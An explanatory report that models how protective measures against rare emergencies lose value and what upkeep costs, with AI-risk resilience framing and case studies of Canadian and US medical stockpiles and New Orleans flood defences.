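# How defences against long-lasting risks decay, and what it costs to maintain them against AI risk

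## How protective measures lose their value and what upkeep means

Societies prepare for rare emergencies mostly by paying for things in advance. Governments stockpile masks and vaccines, engineers build flood walls, hospitals train staff and write plans, and companies install software that blocks attacks. A resilience asset is anything people buy or build beforehand to limit the harm of an emergency. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, borrow from development studies the idea that resilience depends on human, social and political "capital" as well as physical and financial capital. On that view, trained responders and working agencies are resilience assets as much as full warehouses are.

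Most of these assets protect less a few years after purchase than when new. Depreciation is this loss of protective value, expressed as a share per year. Upkeep is the recurring work and money that counter it: replacement, repair, testing, practice and storage. For a danger that may not occur for decades, upkeep can easily cost more than the original purchase.

### Resilience to AI

The case for resilience to AI starts from the assumption that some dangerous capabilities will spread whatever their developers do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of lowering the risk. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI systems exist and who can access them, for example when a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Adaptation reduces the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.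 The paper compares the two approaches to cutting emissions and building flood defences in climate policy.

Bernardi and colleagues point to falling costs as a reason not to rely on the first approach alone. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the firm Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups can afford to train a given model, some will release it without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply strip safeguards from a model once they have its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Restrictions also block good uses, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

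Adaptation can act at three points, which the paper illustrates with spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to their victims). Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for example by keeping staff contact details off the web. Defence makes the attempt fail, through staff training and tools that flag suspect messages. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. For example, a company might keep false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot tell which ones to trust. All of these resilience assets lose value over time, as contact details leak, trained staff leave, and decoy documents go out of date.

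Bernardi and colleagues reserve the word "resilience" for the broader capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing the risks, assessing possible responses, putting the chosen ones in place and measuring how well they work. This definition includes upkeep, so a country that sets up its defences once and then stops has adapted but is not resilient. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, offers road safety as a precedent. Thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and safety campaigns, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The precedent is fair, but these measures need very different amounts of upkeep. Crumple zones are built into the car and need no action from the driver, whereas speed limits work only while somebody enforces them.

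Gandhi and colleagues later turned the idea into a set of indicators for whole countries, including medical stockpiles, specialised training for responders and how quickly organisations install software fixes. They had trouble finding up-to-date information when they tried the framework on Australia, and they acknowledge that it captures a single point in time. That is a serious limitation for studying decay, because two countries with equally large stockpiles could score the same even if one replaces its stock every year and the other's expires next spring. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the indicators to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. By July 2026 the subject had become one of the four main research areas in the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of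 scientific priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026).

The term has since broadened. Zaremba's essay for the OpenAI Foundation, *Resilience in the age of AI*, counts model safety as part of AI resilience, though Bernardi and colleagues would largely class it as capability modification. The wider usage does little harm in a study of upkeep, because tests and safeguards for models age too. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the definition that best suits treating resilience as an asset: resilience means acting before harm occurs to be better placed to limit the damage when it does. Under this definition, protective measures depreciate between the action and the harm.

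Simons and colleagues worry about another way the word "resilience" is stretched. Technology companies have used it in promotional material and to argue against regulation, and using it can shift responsibility to people downstream, who must then adjust to whatever arrives. Upkeep strengthens this complaint, because a donor or company can pay for a defence once, take the credit, and leave a school or hospital with the yearly bill. Governments also have reasons not to invest in resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while an American president can restrict AI companies by acting alone. They judge investment in resilience far less burdensome than enforcing a strict ban on the spread of AI capabilities, but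 they don't estimate the cost of either, and the comparison needs yearly costs as well as initial ones.

People disagree about how long defences against AI risk will need upkeep. Some expect a dangerous transition that ends. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a "rite of passage", and Casper, in *Avoiding Perpetual Risk from TAI* (transformative AI), holds that the acute period of risk must end at some point if AI is to go well, then asks how hard that is to bring about. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* describes a hypothetical period of unusually high existential risk. It cites Carl Shulman's argument that this period will probably last only a few centuries, which is effectively forever for anyone maintaining a stockpile. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) distinguishes transition risk, which a society faces while moving from one level of technology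 to the next, from state risk, which it faces for as long as it stays at a given level. Others doubt that the danger will end as expected. In one scenario in Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, AI that does what its makers want still raises the risk by speeding up other dangerous technologies such as bioengineering. Zaremba calls resilience "a permanent discipline", and his example of fire supports this, since cities still pay for hydrants and fire brigades. Nobody can settle the question now. It matters because a defence that loses a tenth of its value each year may be worth buying against a danger that lasts five years but not against one with no expected end date.

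### Five ways of losing value

Protective value can drain away through at least five routes.

- Physical decay: the rubber strap of a mask perishes in its box.
- Legal expiry: an antibiotic passes its printed date, and a clinic may no longer dispense it even though the tablets still work.
- Obsolescence: an email filter that catches clumsy scams misses the fluent ones that criminals now write with AI.
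- Fading skill: a nurse who last put on a protective suit two years ago gets the steps wrong.
- Lapse of the institution in charge: the flood pumps still run, but the board that used to inspect them has lost its budget.

Different kinds of loss need different remedies. Masks with perished straps can be replaced. Antibiotics past their printed date can be replaced too, but this is wasteful if a laboratory could have tested the old ones and a regulator extended the date. Another copy of an outdated filter doesn't help. People regain lost skills only through practice. When the responsible institution lapses, every other kind of loss speeds up because noticing it is no longer anyone's job.

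A stock is depleted when people use it and do not replace it. This differs from depreciation, which happens while an asset sits unused. A health ministry that hands out 50 million masks in an epidemic is using them as intended, but if it does not reorder, it will have none for the next epidemic. Depletion is easy to see because the inventory records the masks that were handed out. Depreciation is harder to see because the inventory can still list 50 million masks when an unknown number no longer seal against a face.

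### What it takes to stand still

A simple equation describes how a stock changes from one year to the next:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + I

S(t) is the stock of protective measures in year t, measured by what it would cost to buy the part that still protects. Each year a share d of the stock is lost, and I is the amount spent on replacement. If the stock stays at S from one year to the next, then S = (1 − d)S + I, so the yearly spending needed to maintain it is I = dS.

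A stock of defences worth $100 million that loses 10% of its value a year costs $10 million a year to maintain at full value. At constant prices, the owner pays for the whole stock again over ten years. The present cost of maintaining it for decades also depends on the discount rate. If the owner pays nothing for upkeep, about $35 million of useful stock remains after ten years, compared with about $90 million if the loss is 1% a year.

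The equation also covers partial upkeep, which is more common than none. If spending stays fixed below dS, the stock shrinks until the yearly loss equals the spending, at S = I/d. If an owner spends $4 million a year on the $100 million stock, its value will fall towards $40 million. The decline is slow, with about $61 million left after ten years, and the budget doesn't show it because spending stays the same every year.

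Some upkeep lowers d instead of adding to I. If $2 million a year of climate control cuts the annual loss from 10% to 6%, the annual replacement bill falls from $10 million to $6 million, and the owner saves a net $2 million a year. Drills similarly slow the loss of skills.

Using up a stockpile adds to the cost of maintaining it. If an emergency empties the stockpile once every fifty years on average, refilling it costs a further 2% of the stockpile's value per year on average. But the full amount is due just after the emergency, when everyone else is buying too.

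### Will it still work on the day?

A buyer who never intends to pay for upkeep needs a different number: the chance that the emergency arrives while the asset still works. Let emergencies arrive at a constant rate h per year and let the asset fail at a constant rate d per year, each independently of the other. The asset helps only if the emergency comes first. The chance that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−ht) × e^(−dt), and the chance that the emergency then strikes in the next short interval dt is h dt (that last dt is a sliver of time, not the failure rate multiplied by t). Adding up over all future times gives

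P = h / (h + d)

If emergencies come at a rate of 2% a year and an asset fails at a rate of 10% a year, the asset has a 2/(2 + 10) chance, or about 17%, of still working when the first emergency comes. At a failure rate of 1% a year, the chance is 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%. For assets that fade gradually instead of failing outright, the same formula gives the average share of their original value left when the first emergency comes.

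| Rate of emergencies per year | Asset fails at 10% a year | Asset fails at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |

Durability matters more when emergencies are rarer. These figures also assume that the wait has no limit. If the danger is sure to end after ten years, and an emergency with a rate of 2% a year strikes within that time, the less durable asset is still working in about 64% of cases and the more durable one in about 95%. Much of the disagreement about which defences against AI are worth buying could therefore come from people who agree about the defences but have different views of how long the danger will last.

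The failure rates from different causes add up. If a defence has a 10% annual failure rate, with 2 points from physical decay and 8 from obsolescence, perfect storage raises its chance of working when needed from 17% to only 20%. Halving the obsolescence raises it to 25%. The owner of such a defence therefore gains more by keeping it up to date with the threat than by improving its storage.

Inspection does far more than either. With the same failure rate of 10%, an asset that is tested once a year and repaired at once if it has failed will work about 95% of the time. Testing every five years gives about 79%. Annual inspection raises the figure from 17% to 95% without making the asset more durable, but somebody has to keep doing the tests.

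### Where constant rates mislead

A constant failure rate implies that an old asset is no more likely to fail next year than a new one. Few stored goods behave like that. A batch of masks bought in one order may work well for ten years and then go out of date on the same day. Over an unlimited wait, this makes little difference to the overall chance that the goods still work when they are needed, which is about 18% if they all last exactly ten years and 17% if they fail at 10% a year. But the timing in the constant-rate model is wrong. Under that model, about 61% of the goods would still work in year five, when all of them actually do, and a third would still work in year eleven, when none do.

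The equation is also misleading about the budget. It suggests a steady $10 million a year, but the owner pays nothing for a decade and then $100 million at once, possibly under a government that has forgotten why its predecessor bought the masks. Staggered buying avoids this. Replacing a tenth of the stock each year costs a steady $10 million, and no more than a tenth expires at once. Rotation, which means using stored goods in everyday work before they expire, spreads out replacement in the same way with less waste.

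A new method of attack can also make every copy of a defence obsolete on the same day, even before any printed expiry date. For AI, this undermines a second assumption, that emergencies and failures are independent. Narayanan and Kapoor list among the possible shocks a sudden jump in offensive capabilities, or the sudden spread of existing ones after a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them. Such an event could both cause the emergency and defeat the defence. If a share q of emergencies are of this kind, the chance that the asset works falls to (1 − q)h/(h + d). With q at one half, the chance for the durable asset that loses only 1% a year drops from 67% to 33%, and better storage would not recover the difference.

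## Expired masks, vaccines and medicines in the Canadian and US stockpiles

Depreciation is unusually easy to measure in medical stockpiles, because most packages carry an expiry date and auditors can count the ones that have passed it. Canada's federal government keeps masks, drugs and vaccines in the National Emergency Strategic Stockpile, a reserve meant to help provinces whose own supplies run short. The United States has a much larger Strategic National Stockpile, which includes treatments for anthrax, smallpox, nerve agents and radiation. Both governments let important stock expire without replacing it. Canada then bought too much during the pandemic.

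### Canada's masks before the pandemic

In 2018 and 2019 the Public Health Agency of Canada threw out nearly 5.4 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter fine particles, from the federal stockpile it runs. The agency told a parliamentary committee that it discarded 4,545,370 in 2018 and 837,608 in 2019, along with about 2.4 million surgical masks and 1.1 million gloves. It discards such equipment once it passes the limit of acceptable use.

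The 2019 disposal is better known, although the agency had thrown out most of the masks the year before. In September 2019 it closed a warehouse in Regina and sent the contents to the local dump. The Canadian Taxpayers Federation's *Federal government trashed millions worth of PPE before COVID struck* puts the number of N95 masks and other items at two million. The agency's total for all protective equipment that year was 1.9 million pieces, so the two million is probably a count of everything, with N95s making up less than half. Purchase records that the federation obtained support this. The N95s in Regina had cost C$888,150, or about C$1.06 each if they were the 837,608 that the agency reported for the year.

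At that price, replacing the N95s discarded over the two years would have cost about C$5.7 million. The stockpile's entire budget, including salaries, had been around C$3 million a year since 2012–13, according to media lines from the Public Health Agency of Canada (2021). Nancy Hamzawi, the agency's president, told the health committee of the House of Commons of Canada (2026) that the figure before the pandemic was C$5 million, perhaps because she included extra money for particular purchases. She also said the stockpile then had 34 employees. A budget of C$3 million is about C$88,000 per employee, so salaries could have used up most of it. However the budget was split, the yearly spending I was too small to cover the yearly loss dS, so the stock shrank.

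The agency already knew about problems with the stockpile, which its internal audits had been reporting since at least 2010, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices* (May 2021). A House of Commons committee that reviewed the report noted that managers had promised to act on the audits of 2010 and 2013 but had not fully dealt with the main findings. The deputy auditor general told the House of Commons of Canada (2022) that there was no justification for the quantities of equipment held in the stockpile and that some inventory records were inaccurate. Both failings make expiry harder to manage, because nobody can say how many of the 5.4 million masks needed replacing without a target, or be sure which boxes will expire next without reliable records.

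The auditors asked for a comprehensive management plan with clear timelines. In *The National Emergency Strategic Stockpile's Comprehensive Management Plan*, the Public Health Agency of Canada gave itself until May 2024 to start carrying one out. That was a year after the pandemic ended and fourteen years after the 2010 audit.

### Four billion items

In response to the 2020 shortage, Canada's federal government spent more than C$7 billion on protective equipment and medical devices by the end of that year. The Public Health Agency eventually bought more than four billion units and distributed over two billion before demand fell sharply, as the Western Standard reported from the agency's answer to a question in Parliament. The rest went into warehouses. On 22 December 2025 the agency was storing 63,998,450 expired items, including masks, gowns and face shields. They had cost more than C$170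 million, according to the Western Standard, and members of Parliament demanded to know why no senior official had lost their job.

The number of expired items is less damning than it looks, though the anger about it is understandable. They amount to about 1.6% of what the agency bought, and a government that buys for a pandemic of unknown length will probably end up with a surplus if it is to avoid a shortage. The number is also a poor guide to the state of the stockpile. It had fallen to about 21 million by 31 January 2026 because staff were recycling and discarding the goods, which protected no one. The agency had also cleared out stock in 2018 and 2019, and its mistake then was not replacing it. Parliament would learn more from a count of the items still in date, broken down by expiry year.

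Waste and lapsed protection are also easy to confuse in the case of Canada's bird flu vaccine. By March 2025 the Public Health Agency had secured 870,000 doses for people at risk of exposure, such as farmers and vets. More than 95% were still unused when the vaccine expired in February 2026, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Bird flu response working, but risks to public and animal health remain*. An unused vaccine isn't a failure if the outbreak it was meant for never came. It is more worrying that the agency had financial approval to buy more doses but had not decided whether it needed to update its supply, so upkeep was waiting on a decision rather than on money.

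### Two freezer failures

Canada now spends far more on its stockpile. Hamzawi put the 2025–26 budget at over C$220 million and the staff at about 100, and told the committee that Canadians could feel secure in the stockpile. Two recent losses suggest that some routine work still lags behind purchasing.

In December 2024, a box in one of the stockpile's freezers shifted and expanded in the cold, pushing the door slightly open (Ritchie, The Canadian Press, 2026). The agency lost more than C$20 million worth of drugs. Hamzawi told the committee that an internal review had found no single person who deserved a reprimand, and that some standard procedures had needed changing.

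Auditor General Karen Hogan examined the incident in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (2026), which she delivered to Parliament in October. The agency took nine months to produce an action plan and still had not dealt with some of the main causes, including freezer capacity and the temperature monitoring system, according to The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026). Meanwhile, a mechanical failure in another freezer had caused a second loss, according to Duggan and Morrison's *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (2026). The agency said this loss involved a small portion of one treatment for a biological threat.

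Neither loss was related to an expiry date. Frozen drugs may lose almost nothing for years and then lose everything in a day, so an average rate of depreciation describes their decay poorly. Annual inspections would help a great deal with masks but would not have prevented these losses. Protecting frozen drugs requires an alarm that goes off within minutes and someone who responds before the drugs thaw. Such monitoring is cheap relative to the value of the drugs. If better monitoring cost C$1 million a year and prevented one C$20 million loss every twenty years, it would pay for itself.

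The weakness seems to extend beyond health officials. On the same day, Hogan reported that Canada's defence department lacked reliable information about its ammunition and had significant gaps between what it needed and what it had.

### How Ontario's shortage became a glut

Much of the provincial stockpile in Ontario, Canada's most populous province, had already expired when Covid-19 arrived, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario wrote off $1.4 billion of personal protective equipment, auditor finds* (2025). To avoid being unprepared again, the province signed long-term contracts for protective equipment and created an agency, Supply Ontario, to manage the stock. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the province wrote off over a billion items, worth C$1.4 billion, between 2021/22 and 2024/25.

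Some of the protective equipment Ontario bought during the pandemic was of lower quality than it wanted, so it went unused as demand fell. Buying too much, including some poor equipment, was a forgivable error in 2020, when governments were bidding against each other for masks. Most of the write-offs came before Supply Ontario took over the inventory in 2024/25, although TVO, the province's public broadcaster, blamed the new agency for the whole sum.

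The contracts are harder to defend, because they committed the province to keep buying at pandemic levels after the pandemic had ended, partly to support local manufacturers. In 2024/25 Supply Ontario spent C$69 million on new equipment while C$29 million worth of its stock expired. Hospitals could have used up the surplus, but they don't have to draw on the provincial stock and mostly have their own suppliers. TVO notes that other provinces have avoided this problem by making a single agency the sole buyer for their hospitals.

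The waste from such a contract can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a province agrees to buy 100 million masks a year, each with a shelf life of five years, and its hospitals use 30 million a year from the stock, always taking the oldest first. The reserve grows by 70 million a year, and nothing expires for about seven years, by which time the province has 500 million masks and appears well prepared. From then on, 70 million masks expire every year for as long as the contract runs. The province buys too many masks from the first year, but by the time the losses appear in its accounts, the officials who signed the contract may well have moved on.

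The Auditor General of Ontario's *COVID-19 Contracts and Procurement* reported that about C$66 million of equipment expired, was damaged or became obsolete in 2021/22, and warned that more than 100 million N95s, worth over C$81 million, would expire by 2030 unless demand rose. Three years later the outlook had hardly improved. Global News reported from the auditor's 2025 findings that, at current rates of use, the province will have to dispose of 86 million N95s and 376 million surgical masks before the end of the decade, at a cost of about C$126 million.

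### Rotation, and what it cannot cover

The usual way to prevent expiry is to rotate stock through hospitals' daily work, but this works only for a limited amount of stock. The limit depends on how quickly hospitals use the stock and how long it lasts before expiring.

largest reserve without waste = shelf life × yearly use

If masks last five years and hospitals take 30 million a year from the reserve, it can hold 150 million with none expiring. In a larger reserve, some masks will expire before anyone uses them. Only masks taken from the reserve count as yearly use, so hospitals that buy elsewhere, as Ontario's do, don't increase the number it can hold. Persuading them to switch takes some work because respirators vary in shape and a hospital has to check that a new model fits its staff.

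Even perfect rotation can maintain only a limited stock, and a pandemic can easily require more. If hospitals use ten times as many masks in an emergency as in an ordinary year, five years' normal supply lasts six months. A government that wants more must accept some waste or rely on other means, such as reusable respirators and factories on standby.

Vendor-managed inventory applies the same idea further up the supply chain. The government pays a manufacturer or distributor to keep an agreed quantity on hand beyond what it needs for its own business. The company sells the oldest units to its ordinary customers and replaces them with new ones, so the government's share stays fresh without its own warehouses or disposal crews. The US stockpile acquires some of its products this way (Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise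 Multiyear Budget*, 2026). Officials still have to check that the reserve exists, because a company short of stock in a crisis has an incentive to sell the government's share to other customers.

The ceiling applies here too, with the company's ordinary sales as the yearly use. Sales of an anthrax antitoxin or a smallpox drug are close to zero, because hospitals don't treat enough cases to use up a stockpile. The largest reserve that can rotate without waste is therefore also close to zero, whoever stores it. These products most need a government stockpile, since no company would otherwise keep them in quantity. The US agency plans to give priority to products that lack a commercial market, which is sensible, but it leaves the stockpile with goods that can't be rotated before they expire.

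### The smallpox vaccine that expired before mpox

Jynneos, a vaccine against smallpox and mpox (formerly monkeypox), was one such product. The US government paid the Danish company Bavarian Nordic to develop it as a safer alternative to older smallpox vaccines, which can cause severe reactions in people with weakened immune systems or eczema. The stockpile once held tens of millions of doses. When mpox began spreading in the United States in May 2022, about 2,400 usable doses remained, enough to give 1,200 people the two doses each needed.

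*How the U.S. Let 20 Million Monkeypox Vaccine Doses Expire* (2022), Joseph Goldstein's investigation for The New York Times, puts the number of expired doses at 20 million, while others give 28 million. The lower figure matches what Bavarian Nordic supplied under its first large contract, completed in 2013. The higher figure matches that total plus the roughly 8 million doses it delivered under a follow-on order over the next two years. Since nearly the whole supply had expired by 2022, 28 million is the better estimate of the total loss.

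The frozen vaccine had a shelf life of only three years, so keeping 28 million doses in date would have meant buying more than 9 million a year. A freeze-dried version promised to last much longer and be easier to store and ship, and Goldstein found that officials repeatedly chose to fund it instead of quickly replacing the frozen doses as they expired. They were preparing for smallpox, for which the country already had a large supply of an older vaccine, and few people expected mpox to spread widely outside Africa. Meanwhile, the government bought raw vaccine in bulk and left it in Denmark until the company could turn it into the freeze-dried version. As a result, in 2022 the country owned enough raw vaccine for millions of doses, but not in vials that clinics could use.

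Each step made sense if the freeze-dried vaccine was about to arrive, but it took far longer than planned. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, did not license it until 2025. The last frozen doses would have expired around 2018, three years after delivery, which left a gap of about seven years. If emergencies come at a rate of 2% a year, the chance of at least one in seven years is 13%. When the danger is that rare, waiting years for a better product can be a reasonable gamble, but the officials didn't have to risk the whole supply. Buying about 330,000 frozen doses a year would have kept one million in date, enough for 500,000 people, at a small fraction of the cost of full replacement.

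The freeze-dried vaccine is now arriving. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response is buying it to strengthen defences against smallpox and to replace the doses used in the mpox outbreak. It estimates that the stockpile will need $120 million a year from 2027 to take over the upkeep.

### Testing drugs past their expiry dates

For many drugs, the cheapest way to maintain a stockpile is to test whether they still work. An expiry date only shows how long the manufacturer has proven that the product stays within its specification. Manufacturers have little reason to run longer studies, because they sell more when customers throw old stock away. In 1986 the US Defense Department and the FDA set up the Shelf Life Extension Program to do the testing themselves.

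1. A participating agency picks out lots that are close to expiry and valuable enough to justify the cost of testing. A lot is a single production batch.
2. The agency sends samples from each lot to FDA laboratories and pays for the work.
3. Chemists check the samples against the drug's original specification, for example by measuring how much of the active ingredient remains and whether harmful breakdown products have formed.
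4. If the lot passes, FDA scientists judge how much longer it should stay within specification and set a new date. If it fails, the agency disposes of it.
5. The agency relabels its stock of that lot with the new date.
6. Before the new date arrives, the laboratories test the lot again. The cycle continues until the lot fails, the agency uses it up, or further testing is no longer worthwhile.

The main published evidence is *Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon, Taylor and colleagues, 2006), an analysis of the programme's results for 3,005 lots of 122 drug products. The programme extended 88% of the lots by at least one year beyond their original expiry date, and the average extension was 66 months.

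The 88% is a share of lots, or roughly 2,640 of the 3,005. It doesn't mean that 88% of drugs last another five and a half years, or that old drugs keep 88% of their strength. The 66 months is an average over results that varied widely, even between lots of the same drug. Lyon and colleagues concluded that only periodic testing of each lot can assure its quality, so the study doesn't show that an untested drug is good for another 66 months. Unlike pills in a bathroom cabinet, these lots had also always been stored properly.

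Extending the shelf life of drugs can greatly reduce the upkeep of a stockpile. If a drug with a three-year shelf life gets the average extension of 66 months, it lasts eight and a half years, and the share that needs replacing each year falls from 33% to 12%. Over fifty years the owner buys the stock about six times instead of seventeen. In 2016 the US Defense Department spent $3.1 million on its testing programme and avoided replacing $2.1 billion worth of drugs, or $677 for every dollar spent, according to Marshall Allen's *The Myth of Drug Expiration Dates* (2017) for ProPublica. The ratio somewhat overstates the benefit, because the department will still have to replace those drugs eventually. But even if only a hundredth of the saving were real, testing would save nearly seven times what it cost.

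The testing programme serves federal stockpiles, so pharmacies and most hospitals must go by the printed date. State governments that bought their own antibiotics or antivirals could not simply send in samples, and had to discard the same kinds of drugs that federal warehouses were keeping. Since 2013 the FDA has had legal power to extend the dates of some emergency products held outside federal stockpiles, though this does not open the testing programme to everyone. The restriction is reasonable because the FDA can vouch for a batch only if it knows how the owner has stored it. But a state warehouse with reliable temperature records could presumably meet the same standard, and the savings seem large enough to justify checking.

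The programme's results for drugs don't apply to vaccines, whose potency is harder to measure and often depends on unbroken cold storage. Testing a drug also can't show whether the threat has changed. A capsule of TPOXX, a stockpiled antiviral, could pass every chemical test and still be useless against a resistant strain of mpox. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention screens mpox samples for mutations that might cause such resistance.

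### Replacement and new products compete for the same budget

When a drug or vaccine can't be rotated into regular use and its expiry date can't keep being extended, someone must buy replacements every few years. For most of these products, the only buyer is the federal government. The July 2026 budget from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response shows how this obligation grows. The agency's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop new treatments, and the Project BioShield fund covers the first purchases. Once the FDA has approved a product, responsibility for it can pass to the stockpile, which must then pay for storage, maintenance and replacement out of its annual budget. Each product the stockpile takes on this way therefore adds a permanent cost to a budget separate from the one that funded its development.

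Thirteen products are making this move between 2025 and 2029, including treatments for anthrax, botulism, smallpox, Ebola and radiation injury. The table compares the estimated cost of replacing them with the stockpile's budget if Congress holds it at the level the president requested for 2026.

| Fiscal year | Stockpile budget, held at 2026 level ($ million) | Officials' estimate of need ($ million) | Replacing the thirteen products ($ million) |
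|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 980 | 980 | 126 |
| 2026 | 750 | 750 | 142 |
| 2027 | 750 | 2,052 | 784 |
| 2028 | 750 | 2,120 | 810 |
| 2029 | 750 | 2,322 | 947 |

From 2027, replacing these thirteen products would cost more than the stockpile's entire budget, leaving nothing for rent, staff, or the chemical antidotes, antibiotics and flu antivirals it already has to replace. The yearly amounts for the thirteen products add up to $2.8 billion over the five years. The text of the same document gives a much lower figure for transition and replacement, $854 million, and does not explain the difference. Even $854 million is more than a full year's budget at the 2026 level.

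These estimates are what officials say they would need if no other priority competed for the money, and agencies seldom underestimate their needs under that assumption. They also leave out emergency funding, which Congress has often provided once a crisis is under way. But even if the exact sums are wrong, developing new products still conflicts with replacing old ones. Officials estimate that the whole federal effort on medical defences needs $66.9 billion over the five years and would fall $33.5 billion short at 2026 funding levels. Most of the shortfall, $27.9 billion, is at BARDA, which develops new products. If Congress closed that gap without changing the stockpile's budget, there would be more treatments that nobody has the money to replace.

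A product can be expensive to stockpile even if it has a commercial market. Leukine, which helps bone marrow recover from radiation and is also routinely used in cancer treatment, is the most expensive of the thirteen products, and officials expect to spend $191.5 million a year on it from 2027. If a product has no other customers, a manufacturer that gets no repeat orders may close its production line. The agency warns that the country could then lose the product altogether, along with the money it spent on development.

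Officials have lowered their earlier cost estimates for an anthrax vaccine, Jynneos and two Ebola treatments, which didn't match past funding or existing manufacturing. The new estimates cover replacing what the stockpile already has and taking on the products in transition. They don't include the cost of reaching the quantities needed according to the government's own risk assessments.

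## Flood defences around New Orleans and the cost of deferred maintenance

The US stockpile has to maintain products that another budget paid to develop. Similarly, the US federal government hands flood defences over to state and local governments. The largest example surrounds New Orleans, where Hurricane Katrina broke through the old defences in August 2005. The US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that builds many of the country's big flood works, replaced them with a ring of levees (long banks of earth), concrete flood walls, gates and pumps. *The Greater New Orleans Hurricane and Strom Damage Risk Reduction System (HSDRRS)* (Autin, 2025), by the Corps's district commander, puts the cost of construction at $14.6 billion.

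The system has to hold back a storm surge with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Engineers call this a 100-year storm, which makes it sound rarer than it is. The chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39%. In 2007 such a storm could have left more than 8 feet of water in the area. With the finished system, Autin expects mostly less than 2 feet.

### Why a levee loses height

A new levee presses on the soft clay and peat beneath it and slowly squeezes out the water, so the ground compacts and the levee sinks. This process, called consolidation, is fastest just after construction. The surrounding land is sinking too, partly because people drain wetlands and pump out groundwater. This sinking is physical decay, but levees also become obsolete as the sea rises, because even one that never sank would protect less each year.

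Marsh loss, like a rising sea, can weaken a city's flood protection even if the levee board keeps every mile of levee at its design height. A strip of wetland east of New Orleans slows storm surge before it reaches Lake Pontchartrain, but the strip is eroding quickly. A $101 million project to restore part of it could begin in 2027, according to *A shrinking strip of New Orleans marsh helps protect 1.5 million people* (Baurick, 2026).

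Engineers restore a levee's lost height with a "lift". Crews scrape off the grass and a fabric mat, pile on more earth and put the surface back, as Scientific American's *After a $14-Billion Upgrade, New Orleans' Levees Are Sinking* describes. The added weight compacts the soil further, so some stretches need several lifts. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers expected this and built the levees west of the Mississippi on a narrow base, planning to raise them later, according to its *West Bank and Vicinity (WBV), Louisiana, Final General Reevaluation Report* (2021).

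Some stretches needed raising almost at once. In 2013 the Corps was spending $1.3 million on about 4,000 feet of levee in the far east of the city that had already sunk too low to protect against a 100-year storm (Insurance Journal, 2013). That is only about 0.2% of the 350-mile system, but water pours through the lowest point, so the average height of the ring is a poor guide to its protection.

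### Measuring the sinking from orbit

In 2025 Simone Fiaschi and colleagues published a satellite study of the sinking, which Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, described that August. They used radar interferometry (InSAR), in which a satellite sends radar waves to the ground and records the reflections. If the ground has moved by the next pass, the waves come back slightly out of step with the earlier ones. Researchers can detect movement of a few millimetres a year by combining many passes.

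The team mapped ground movement across the city for 2002–2007 and 2016–2020. In both periods much of Greater New Orleans moved by less than 2 mm a year. But in the later period some concrete flood walls near the airport and along the Mississippi sank by more than 10 mm a year, and parts of the airport by up to 27 mm. At a steady 10 mm a year, a wall would drop half a metre in fifty years. The real walls will probably drop less, because they were fairly new and still settling.

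Li, Törnqvist and Chen (2026) advise the utmost caution with satellite-derived rates of elevation change below 5 mm a year, especially where there is vegetation. In *Evaluating InSAR-derived rates of surface-elevation change along the central U.S. Gulf Coast*, they compared two other satellite datasets for the region. The average rates were similar, but the maps hardly agreed on which places were sinking (R² = 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Agreement was much better in densely built areas.

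The result for the flood walls holds up fairly well against this criticism, since concrete reflects radar strongly and the measured rate is twice that threshold. The finding that much of the city is stable is less secure. Grass-covered levees are probably the hardest part of the ring to measure from orbit, so their owners still need ground surveys. The City of New Orleans' *Assessment of Land Subsidence* (2023) reports that the ground also rises and falls during the year as the soil swells and shrinks, and is lowest in January to March and highest in July and August. A levee surveyed one winter and again the next summer could therefore seem to be sinking more slowly than it is.

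Some of the sinking is reversible. The Michoud district sank while a power plant pumped out groundwater, then rose by up to 6 mm a year after the pumping stopped in 2016. Limiting groundwater pumping is therefore a form of maintenance that slows the sinking.

### The 2019 warning

The law that funded the system did not provide for future levee lifts. In April 2019 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers said in its *Notice of Intent To Prepare a Draft Environmental Impact Statement* that the system could fall below its 100-year standard "as early as 2023". According to the notice, the Corps would then have to tell the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and the area could lose the accreditation it needs for federal flood insurance.

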